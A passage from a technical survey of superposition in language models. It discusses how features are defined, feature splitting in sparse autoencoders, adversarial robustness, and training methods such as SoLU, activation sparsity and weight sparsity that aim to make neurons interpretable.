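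But a circuit can have few neurons without those neurons being monosemantic. In the athlete network, a study of one athlete at a time would find a small and accurate circuit, although every neuron in it also serves other athletes. Finding out whether Llama's neurons are shared in this way would require checking what the 200 agreement neurons do in unrelated text. Arora and colleagues also label each neuron in the Dallas circuit with a plus or minus sign, because its positive and negative values can have different meanings, as in an antipodal pair.

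Matching autoencoders is a modest achievement if they often miss the true features, as synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggest. The circuits are also more complex than their neuron counts imply, since preserving 80% of the model's preference took about 100,000 connections between neurons.

Even if individual neurons were readable, the residual stream could still have superposition. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and each neuron adds its output to the stream along its own direction, but the stream has only 4,096 dimensions. If every neuron in one layer represented a separate feature that later layers used, the stream would have to carry 3.5 features per dimension from that layer alone.

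## What would count as a superposition-free model of equal capability

A model can have readable neurons and still represent more features in its residual stream than the stream has dimensions. Whether such a model is superposition-free depends on how one defines a feature, which part of the network one examines and how much overlap one tolerates. "Equal capability" is just as ambiguous, because two models with the same loss can differ in what they have learned and in how vulnerable they are to adversarial attacks.

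### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions:

1. A feature is any function of the input. This admits too much. "Cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat + car" looks like a mixture, but the definition covers all three.
2. A feature is a property that people can understand. This leaves out useful properties that nobody has a concept for yet, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might discover.
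3. A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify, because they turn up in one capable vision model after another.

*Toy Models of Superposition* uses a working definition of a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The paper calls this definition "slightly circular" and warns against settling on any definition too early. Its toy data follow the same definition, with each synthetic feature standing for a neuron in an imagined larger network without superposition.

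Defining a feature as whatever reliably gets its own neuron in a large enough network makes it circular to ask whether superposition can be removed. Such a network has a neuron for every feature by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The definition also doesn't specify how large is large enough, or how often a feature must get its own neuron to count as "reliably" doing so. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 5% of the features end up on a shared neuron in any one training run.

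The list of features may keep growing as networks get wider. Gurnee and colleagues saw some properties split into finer ones as language models grew, and sparse autoencoders show the same pattern. If networks 10 and 100 times wider than today's both had neurons dedicated to the same properties, that list could serve as a standard for smaller networks, and the circularity would matter little.

### Feature splitting

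Feature splitting happens when a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A larger autoencoder replaced it with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and checked whether its reconstruction of the activations improved. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information it already had. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Reconstruction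 error was still falling in the last doubling of size, from 1.21 to 1.14, so no autoencoder in the series had a complete list of features.

The larger autoencoders also contained latents that combined several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on the latent directions of a large one, and it split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the large autoencoder's latents are more than sums of these parts.

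Compound latents appear because training rewards an autoencoder for using few latents at once. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger autoencoder can learn nine, one for each combination, and use a single latent for the blue square.

Whether a layer has superposition depends on what we count as its features. Suppose a layer has six neurons, one for each of three colours and three shapes. It has no superposition if the features are the individual colours and shapes. But if we count the nine colour-shape combinations as the features, the direction for "blue square" is the sum of the "blue" and "square" neurons, so it overlaps with the direction for "blue circle". A ReLU readout can still recover all nine combinations, so the layer has superposition,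 with nine overlapping, recoverable features in six dimensions.

A network might still have one true list of features that autoencoders fail to find. The autoencoders' training objective causes some of the splitting, and synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues show how badly autoencoders can miss known features. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and are unsure whether a unique list exists. But their results show that the number of features, and hence the required width, can't be inferred from the size of a dictionary.

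Rare concepts also make it hard to say how wide a superposition-free model must be. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to have a latent for it. A definite width would therefore need a cut-off, such as including only features that are active at least once in a million tokens.

### Features that fill a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the definition of a feature to several dimensions. It reports circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic on days and months, such as finding the day two days after Friday.

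When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, whether it uses superposition depends on how features are counted. If each day is a feature, the circle represents seven features in two dimensions, and a superposition-free model would need seven dimensions. If the day of the week is one two-dimensional feature, there is no superposition, and two dimensions are enough. To allow for multidimensional features, the no-overlap condition would have to apply to whole subspaces, so that the plane for days of the week was at right angles to the plane for months.

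The choice matters less if the model treats the days as seven separate points and never uses the arcs between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this with natural text and, as its title indicates, disputes the ring. Weekday activations appear between the seven points, but the surrounding words might have shifted them there without any movement around the circle. To separate the two explanations, the paper makes seven versions of each passage that ends in a weekday, changing only the final day.

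### Readable features and used features

Counting every property that a readout can recover creates a different problem. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough untrained layer of ReLU neurons with random weights lets a linear readout recover the AND of every pair of sparse input features.

The readout for features a and b sorts the neurons into those whose weights for a and b have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. It subtracts the average activation of the second group from that of the first. Suppose the weights come from a standard normal distribution. If only a is active, both groups average 0.40, so the result is 0. If both features are active, their contributions add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the averages are 0.80 and 0.33. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a reading of 1.

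Random variation between neurons makes this reading inexact, but the error shrinks as the layer widens. With 10,000 neurons and one or two active features, the error is typically about 0.03. For 1,000 input features, an untrained layer of this size therefore has about 50 readable ANDs per neuron, as many as the hand-built layer described earlier. If every readable function counted as a feature, any such layer would have superposition, and we could learn nothing about the effects of training from finding it.

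The obvious fix is to count only the features the network uses. Hänni and colleagues likewise argue that finding a direction with a probe that predicts a concept well is not strong evidence that the model uses the concept. They suggest this explains why Samuel Marks could read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models. The XOR of a and b is true when exactly one of them is, and it equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so a probe can read it whenever it can read the AND.

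Testing for use means changing the activations and watching the output. Shi and colleagues distinguish several strengths of evidence:

- Replacing the layer's activations with a reconstruction from the proposed features leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.
- Removing or amplifying one feature changes the behaviour through the pathway that the researcher claimed.
- The account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions that the researcher did not use to build it.

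Changing the output by pushing activations along a direction isn't enough to show that the model uses that direction as a separate feature. Suppose that a layer has one neuron for "French" and one for "recipe", and that later layers use them separately. Pushing the activations along the sum of the two directions still changes the output, which could suggest a third feature, "French + recipe". The test should therefore check whether the combined push does anything beyond the two separate ones. If it doesn't, the third feature is unnecessary.

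A model's use of a rare feature is also hard to detect, because removing the feature changes the output only on the few inputs that contain it. A researcher who never tests those inputs will conclude that the model does not use the feature.

### Where to look and how much overlap to allow

A transformer can be free of superposition in one place and not in another. In the MLP layers, one can check whether each neuron represents a single feature. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there one can only check whether feature directions overlap. Attention heads also work in small subspaces where features can overlap. In every ordinary model, the output head scores more tokens than it has dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 tokens per dimension. If each token counts as a feature, no ordinary model is entirely free of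 superposition.

How much overlap between feature directions the standard allows matters as much as where in the network it applies. Elhage and colleagues say that a representation has no superposition if WᵀW, the table of inner products between feature directions, is invertible, which requires only that no direction is a linear combination of the others. Two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane pass this test, although they overlap. If the features have strengths 2 and 1, projecting onto their directions gives readings of 2.5 and 2. A linear readout can recover the first strength exactly by taking 4/3 of the first reading minus 2/3 of the second, which is 2. A stricter standard would require all directions to be at right angles, which helps a researcher who wants to find features and remove them one at a time.

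Trained weights are never exactly perpendicular, so the stricter standard needs a threshold. Limiting the overlap between each pair of features does not work, because about 8,300 dimensions can hold a billion features with every overlap below 0.1, and a model that did this would pass as superposition-free. The test has to account for the number of features per dimension.

If we test recovery instead, we have to decide which combinations of features must be recoverable. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the input with all three features equally active landed on the same point as the input with none. Some pairs of inputs always collide like this when a layer has more feature directions than dimensions and any number of features can be active at any strength. A layer with superposition therefore always fails if every combination must be recoverable, but it can easily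 pass if only typical sparse combinations must be.

### Equal loss, different knowledge

Average loss is the usual measure of a language model's capability, but it barely reflects rare knowledge. Suppose each of 1,000 facts matters on one token in a million, and a model gives the right token a probability of 90% if it has learned the fact and 1% if it hasn't. Missing a fact then raises the loss on that token by about 4.5, but missing all 1,000 raises the average loss by only 0.0045. If the average loss is 2.5, a model could make up for the missing facts by having about 0.2% lower loss on everything else.

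If the compression argument is right, a narrow layer without superposition would drop rare features first and read the common ones with less interference. A comparison at equal loss could then hide the difference it was meant to detect. Measuring knowledge of common and rare facts separately would reveal that difference.

### Equal loss, different robustness

Models with the same accuracy on ordinary inputs can also respond very differently to inputs altered to mislead them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which the correct answer is always computable. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions and then scores each class.

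They searched for small input changes that would alter the trained networks' predictions, and counted an attack as successful only if the input's correct answer stayed the same. To turn class A into class B, the attacker has to move the hidden vector along the difference between the two class directions. If other class directions overlap with this difference, small changes to the evidence for those classes help push the vector across the boundary. The attacks matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

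When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the rest, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no success. Evidence for other classes no longer helped, so changing the prediction meant changing the right answer too. In a separate test, Stevinson and colleagues measured the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

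| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Even with one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100%, but this measure also counts inputs the network got wrong before any attack. Each row compares networks with different numbers of classes, so part of the decline could come from a harder task. The differences between the rows show that superposition is not the only factor.

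The result did not carry over to a more realistic network. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with a narrow layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the output. With two dimensions, the overlap between class directions predicted the pattern of the attacks well (correlation 0.89), but with ten it hardly did (0.16). Accuracy under attack was between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 58% to 89%. Removing most of the overlap at the output therefore changed how the attacks worked but did not stop them.

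They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers, which they did not remove, or from something unrelated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours superposition as the explanation, arguing that negative biases suppress interference only while its total is small, and that an attacker can choose combinations of features that make it large at every layer.

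A superposition-free model could match an ordinary one on average loss, but get fewer rare facts right and be less vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Which model is more capable would depend on what it is used for.

### Three hard cases

A lookup table can compute any function of ten yes/no inputs with 1,024 neurons, each of which fires for exactly one input pattern. The neurons don't interfere with each other, each has a precise meaning, and the network is right on every input. So superposition can always be removed when the possible inputs are finite and network size doesn't matter. But each extra input doubles the number of neurons, and a table built from a sample of texts would fail on new ones. The table also explains little, because a list of patterns doesn't show what they have in common. A model of equal capability has to handle inputs outside the training data, and understanding it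 takes more than removing superposition.

Two neurons can be redundant, with both responding to the same feature and nothing else. Jermyn and colleagues found five features with such a pair in their most monosemantic toy network. This is not superposition, since one feature occupies two dimensions. But removing either neuron may change little, because the other still represents the feature, so testing one neuron at a time could wrongly suggest that the model uses neither. Removing neurons in pairs would catch this, but a layer with 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs.

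A model could have one feature per MLP neuron and still have superposition in its residual stream. If every MLP neuron in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B stood for one feature, each layer would still put 3.5 features per dimension into the stream, where random directions typically overlap by 1/64. If 1% of a layer's neurons fired at strength 1, these overlaps would add interference of about 0.19 to the signal that a later neuron reads, though a negative bias could remove most of it. An auditor who wanted a readable list of neurons could accept this model, but deleting a concept from the stream would still disturb others.

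### Measurable substitutes

Since the full phrase has no agreed test, researchers have to measure something narrower.

The number of recoverable features per dimension, which Shi and colleagues call the packing degree, is the measure closest to the definition of superposition. It depends on the readout. If the readout must explain more than half of each feature's variance, the antipodal pair in one dimension scores 2 with a ReLU readout but 0 with a linear one when features are rare. The measure also needs a list of features, which is available for toy models but not for language models. It doesn't account for whether the network uses those features, so the random layer would score about 50 if the list included every pairwise AND.

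Comparing circuit size at matched loss doesn't require a list of features. A researcher picks a task, finds the smallest set of neurons and connections that performs it in each of two models with the same overall loss, and compares the sizes. Gao and colleagues used this kind of comparison for their weight-sparse models. It covers only the tasks tested, and it doesn't show whether a neuron in one circuit also serves unrelated tasks. Models with the same loss can also still differ in rare knowledge and robustness.

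The easiest measure to explain is the share of neurons that pass a one-concept test. Jermyn and colleagues could run such a test because they knew every feature in their toy model. In a language model, the tester has to decide what counts as a single concept, and a neuron for the word "bank" could pass or fail depending on that decision. A layer without superposition also scores low if its features don't line up with individual neurons. The score rises if a model gains many one-concept neurons that barely affect its output, so the measure should weight each neuron by its effect on the output.

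The measures disagree on simple cases:

| Case | Features per dimension | Neurons in the circuit for one feature or input | Neurons that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, one feature per input | 1 | 1 | All |
| Redundant pair | 0.5 | 2 | All |
| Two features rotated off two neurons | 1 | 2 | None |
| Antipodal pair, ReLU readout | 2 | 1 | None |
| Clean neurons, mixed stream | 1 in the neurons, 3.5 in the stream | 1 | All |

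By circuit size alone, the antipodal pair, which is in superposition, looks cleaner than the rotated pair, which is not.

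## Reducing superposition with sparse activations: methods and their cost

Several methods try to prevent superposition during training by limiting how many neurons can be active at once or how strongly they can fire. This favours features represented by a single neuron, because a feature spread over many neurons needs all of them to fire. These methods tend to make neurons easier to interpret. The loss in capability ranges from almost none to as much as halving the model's size would cause, but when the loss is small, it is unclear whether the method has removed the superposition or only moved it.

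### An L1 penalty in toy models

Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations h, λ‖h‖₁, to the loss. This raised the loss on the original task. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features whose importance falls below a threshold, especially features that don't line up with a neuron.

The threshold follows from a single-feature example. Suppose the feature has importance v, is active at strength 1 with probability p, and sits on one neuron with weight w. The toy models use the same weight for storing and reading, so the output is w². Storing the feature gives an error of pv(1 − w²)² plus a penalty of λpw, while dropping it gives an error of pv. The probability p cancels, so the threshold doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. Storing it gives a lower total only if λ is below v(2w − w³) for some w, which means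 λ must be below about 1.09v.

At the threshold the best weight is 0.82, so the reading is only two thirds of the true strength. As λ rises, the penalty therefore first weakens a feature and then removes it all at once. A feature spread evenly over four neurons incurs twice the penalty, so its threshold falls to 0.54v and it must be twice as important for the model to keep it.

In an antipodal pair where both features have p = 0.01 and their importances are 1 and 0.1, the weighted error without a penalty is about 0.00011. A penalty of λ = 0.15 is above the less important feature's threshold, so the network drops that feature. This removes the superposition but raises the error to about 0.001, nine times as much.

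If the two features are equally important, the penalty does not separate them. Both stay on the shared neuron until λ passes their common threshold, and then both disappear. This fits the finding of Lecomte and colleagues that an L1 penalty leaves antipodal pairs in place. Results are better in layers with spare neurons, where Jermyn and colleagues obtained highly monosemantic networks without a higher loss.

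### Why a small reduction costs little

Elhage and colleagues also argue that a small reduction in superposition should have essentially no effect on performance. If the loss varies smoothly with the amount of superposition, its slope must be zero at the level training settles on, since otherwise slightly more or less superposition would lower the loss. Near that level, the loss rises only with the square of the change in superposition. They therefore expect that something like a mild L1 penalty could achieve this small reduction in an ordinary architecture.

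The antipodal pair can also illustrate this, with equal importance and p = 0.01. If the first feature's weight stays at 1 while the second's shrinks from −1 to 0, the size of their overlap falls from 1 to 0.

| Overlap | Error | Share of the cost of full removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.0003 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.0057 | 56% |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100% |

The first 5% cut in overlap raises the loss by about 1% as much as full removal would. The next 5% raises it three times as much as the first, because the network is no longer at the optimum, where the slope of the loss is zero. Removing overlap in many small steps therefore does not keep the total increase small. The increase from full removal depends on how much the dropped features contributed to performance, which cannot be inferred from the slope at the optimum.

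The small reduction in overlap that hardly hurts performance also barely improves interpretability. At an overlap of 0.95, the neuron still responds to both features and would be about as hard to interpret as before. The argument is more useful for a large model with many features, where a small reduction might remove some weak overlaps and make it easier for a sparse autoencoder to find the remaining features.

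The phase changes in the toy models also complicate reducing superposition. The best weights change abruptly at the boundary between shared and dedicated features, so a network that starts well inside the shared region has to move far from its original optimum to cross it.

Accidental mixing is an exception because it may be far from the best arrangement to begin with. The flat-optimum argument therefore doesn't limit how much accidental mixing a better training method could remove without hurting performance.

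### Softmax linear units

The first serious attempt in large language models was a new activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, which appeared a few months before the toy-model paper, replaced the function that the MLP neurons apply with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The softmax takes the exponential of each input and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives each neuron a share between 0 and 1. Each neuron then outputs its input times its share, so neurons with large inputs suppress the others.

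Suppose a layer has four neurons. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) gives an output of about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged. An input of (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but each neuron keeps only a quarter of its activation. The output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1 instead of 4. Features spread over several neurons therefore lose most of their strength.

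To measure the effect, the researchers sampled 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading passages that made it fire strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary models.

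In the 64-layer model, the share of interpretable neurons rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. The paper suggests that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about deep models weakens the effect.

SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following the SoLU with a layer normalisation, which rescales a list of activations to a standard size. The SoLU models then performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. In most cases the difference in loss was about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), against total losses of 1.6 to 3. On separate tests, SoLU models seemed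 better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The researchers saw no systematic trend across tests, but a loss of rare features would be expected to show up in trivia.

The extra normalisation makes the result hard to interpret, because it undoes much of what SoLU does. An input of (2, 2, 0, 0) leaves the SoLU as about (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), while (4, 0, 0, 0) leaves it as (3.8, 0, 0, 0), three times as long. After normalisation, both have the same length. The denominator of the softmax has no effect on what later layers receive, because it scales the whole layer by one number and the normalisation cancels that scaling.

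Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that the models kept superposition in small activations. They checked one neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among roughly a thousand examples, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, and was done by one researcher, though he found the effect striking. If the suspicion is right, the SoLU activations make only part of what the layer represents readable, and an auditor could mistake that part for a complete list of features.

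The researchers also later became more pessimistic about their measure. It shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly, and training that favours clean strong firings can leave the weak ones mixed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that a local constraint may not remove a network's incentive to compress, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example through weight sparsity.

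Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the normalisation let them through again. The researchers regard this as real but circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. However, they first added the normalisation to fix the scale of the activations and improve optimisation, and it may have helped for that reason too. The 30% to 50% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of how much superposition contributed to these models' performance.

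### Why some researchers gave up on architectural fixes

The Anthropic group kept trying to build sparse models for another year. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that they even trained models in which only one neuron in the layer was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that no architectural change would produce a fully monosemantic language model, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

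Their explanation is that the loss used to train language models can be lower with a mixed neuron even when no two features overlap. In a simple example, a layer has one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. The features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

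- If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain of the next token whenever it fires. On the other three quarters of inputs, it has to divide its prediction equally among three tokens, which costs ln 3, or 1.10. The average loss is 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose between, whether the neuron fires or not. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

The polysemantic neuron lowers the loss more because it splits the inputs more evenly. In this set-up, a neuron that fires on a fraction q of inputs lowers the loss by −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1/2. With 1,000 equally common features instead of four, a neuron that fires on one feature lowers the loss by 0.008, and a neuron that fires on 500 of them lowers it by 0.69.

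Adding neurons does not remove the incentive for each neuron to represent several features, as long as there are more features than neurons. Suppose there are 100 such features and ten neurons, and exactly one neuron fires on each input. If nine neurons represent one feature each and the tenth represents the other 91, the loss is 4.1. If each neuron represents ten features, the loss is 2.3.

This differs from superposition. When the neuron fires, nothing in the layer distinguishes A from B, so no readout can recover them separately. A network with superposition keeps the distinction, though with some interference. Someone who defined features by what the layer stores could call the neuron monosemantic, with "A or B" as its feature, but that label would not help a reader understand what the neuron means.

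Bricken and colleagues add that squared error need not create the same incentive, and the example confirms it. Suppose the model has to output a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and we charge it the squared error instead. With four equally common features, the two neurons tie. With unequal frequencies, the two losses can prefer different neurons:

| Frequencies of A, B, C, D | Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
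|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 25% each | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | A | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | A and D | 0.59 | 0.40 |

In the lower half of the table, cross-entropy still favours the mixed neuron, while squared error favours the clean one. Toy models that use squared error may therefore overestimate how easily a sparse language model becomes monosemantic.

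However, this argument, like the compression argument, depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the model could assign one each to A, B and C, represent D by leaving all three inactive, and bring the loss to zero, so mixing would give no advantage. The argument therefore rules out fully monosemantic models only if the useful distinctions in text outnumber the neurons in any practical model. That is plausible for web text, which contains so many rare facts and phrases. It is less obvious that most neurons would have to be mixed in a sparse layer many times wider than usual.

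### Language models with very sparse activations

Later work has shown that activation sparsity itself does little harm to performance. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA (*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, 2026) trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters with a ReLU in the MLP layers and an L1 penalty on the activations. Their goal was to save computation by skipping inactive neurons.

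In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each MLP layer has 5,632 neurons. Even without a penalty, only 911 of them were active on an average token. At the penalty the researchers recommend, fewer than 30 were, which is about 0.5%. The average accuracy over seven tests of reasoning and logic hardly changed:

| Parameters | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
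| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

Cetin and colleagues attribute the differences to chance. Larger models also became sparser, with an average of 39 active neurons in the smallest and 24 in the largest. Performance began to decline when fewer than 0.5% of neurons were active.

In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed within 2% of the unpenalised baseline up to a penalty somewhat above the recommended one. If the baseline loss were 2.5, a 2% rise would be 0.05 nats. In the SoLU experiments, 0.01 nats corresponded to about 5% of model size, so by that measure the rise would be like making the model a fifth smaller. The true rise at the recommended setting may be much smaller, and the SoLU figure comes from different models. But a rise of up to 2% is not obviously negligible, and tests of reasoning would not show whether the model had lost knowledge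 of rare facts.

High sparsity also occurs in models not designed to be interpretable. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing activations compactly, found that 92.7% of MLP activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses squared ReLU. In a much smaller model with the same activation function, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

### Cleaner neurons or quieter ones

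A neuron that fires rarely can still be polysemantic. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the L1 penalty, an average neuron fires on about one token in 200. At that rate, it could respond to 5,000 different features that each appear once in a million tokens. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found combined many rare, unrelated phrases.

Cetin and colleagues mainly measured how many neurons fire on each token, not what each neuron responds to. Tokens followed by predictable text, such as parts of web links, activated few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. These counts indicate how the model distributes computation across tokens, but not whether each neuron responds to a single feature.

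A single MLP neuron in these sparse language models could also represent an antipodal pair, meaning two features with opposite signs. This is possible because each neuron multiplies a ReLU output, which cannot be negative, by a second value that can have either sign. An L1 penalty does not break up such pairs. Whether the models learn them is an open question.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) builds sparsity into the architecture with an activation function that keeps only the k largest activations. It reports competitive performance with "only moderate increases in model size", and neurons that specialise more in particular concepts.

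Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give the most direct comparison in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 small language models, each with five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In the sparse versions, each MLP layer applies a ReLU and then sets all but the K largest activations to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight are active on any token.

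To score a neuron, a language model described the neuron based on the passages that activated it most. The language model then used only that description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. Random guessing scores 0.5. The scores below are averages over 100 neurons per model.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
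| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, at most 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain comes from sparsity, since the dense model of the same width scored far lower. The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, and each responded to a specific concept, such as verbs of planning or loud noises. So in this case the neurons became more specific as well as less often active. The sparse model needed eight times the width to match the dense model's loss.

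Across their models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss roughly followed

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%. A model that allows eight active neurons instead of 64 therefore needs about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. Very wide and sparse layers run into another problem, neurons that never fire. They made up 3.5% of the main model and 22.9% of a model twice as wide with the same limit of eight, even though the researchers regularly reset inactive neurons during training.

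The scoring method shares some of the SoLU measure's weakness. It samples a neuron's active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, so weak firings count for little. This problem is less severe here. At most eight neurons per layer have nonzero activations, so the model cannot encode features in small activations across thousands of neurons.

A follow-up experiment supports the compression view. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP layer to reproduce what a sparse one computes, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. The same computation can thus exist in a wide layer with readable neurons or a narrow layer with mixed ones. A dense model trained directly on text might not arrive at this particular mixture.

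TinyStories is an easy case because its vocabulary and the world it describes are small. A layer with 8,192 neurons may come close to having one for each distinction that matters, in which case the argument of Bricken and colleagues is weak. A model trained on web text would need far more neurons.

The sparse model still has superposition outside its MLP neurons, in the residual stream. Each layer's 8,192 neurons write to a stream of 256 dimensions, so if each neuron represents its own feature, a single layer adds 32 features per dimension. The dense model with the same loss has 1,024 neurons per layer, or four per dimension. Widening the MLP layers to make the neurons readable increases the number of directions that must share the stream.

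## Weight-sparse transformers and their price in compute

Setting most of a network's weights to zero limits how each neuron reads from and writes to the residual stream, which sparse activations do not do. Gao and colleagues trained language models this way and published the results in November 2025.

### Why few connections discourage sharing

Each neuron in a weight-sparse model connects to only a few channels, which are the individual coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron needs 50 weights to read or write a concept spread over 50 channels, but only one if the concept is on a single channel. With a fixed budget of nonzero weights, training should therefore favour keeping each concept in few channels.

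The budget also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it lacks in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream doesn't change an ordinary model's output as long as the weights rotate with it. But rotation turns a sparse weight matrix into a dense one, which exceeds the budget.

The theory of shared neurons also suggests that the approach should work. Sharing saves neurons but not connections, so a model with many neurons and few connections benefits less from sharing.

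A post by a team member on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that sparse weights are a straightforward way to exclude "interference weights", which are connections between features that exist only because the features' directions overlap.

Neurons can still be shared when weights are sparse. In the hand-built network that recognises athletes, each neuron has only eight inputs but helps recognise four athletes.

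### Training a model that is mostly zeros

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 channels. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code that GPT-4 models had written. The method adds one operation to ordinary training:

1. Take a normal optimiser step, which updates every weight.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
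3. Start with all weights nonzero and lower that fraction steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains.

Because the optimiser still computes an update for every weight, a zeroed weight can return if its update is large enough.

In a model with 2,048 channels, an MLP neuron has 4,096 possible connections, half inputs and half outputs. If one in 1,000 weights is nonzero, the neuron keeps about four. The researchers also prevented neurons from falling below four nonzero weights, to reduce the number of dead neurons. They later doubted the rule was worth keeping because it raised the loss.

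"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" combined weight sparsity with mild activation sparsity, leaving about one activation in four nonzero. The activation sparsity helped up to a point, but much sparser activations worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size.

Two design choices make the task easier. A dense table scores the next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The vocabulary also has only 2,048 tokens, so the output head scores one token per channel and the token directions don't have to overlap, as they do in ordinary models. A model of general text with a normal vocabulary would need a much wider residual stream to avoid that overlap.

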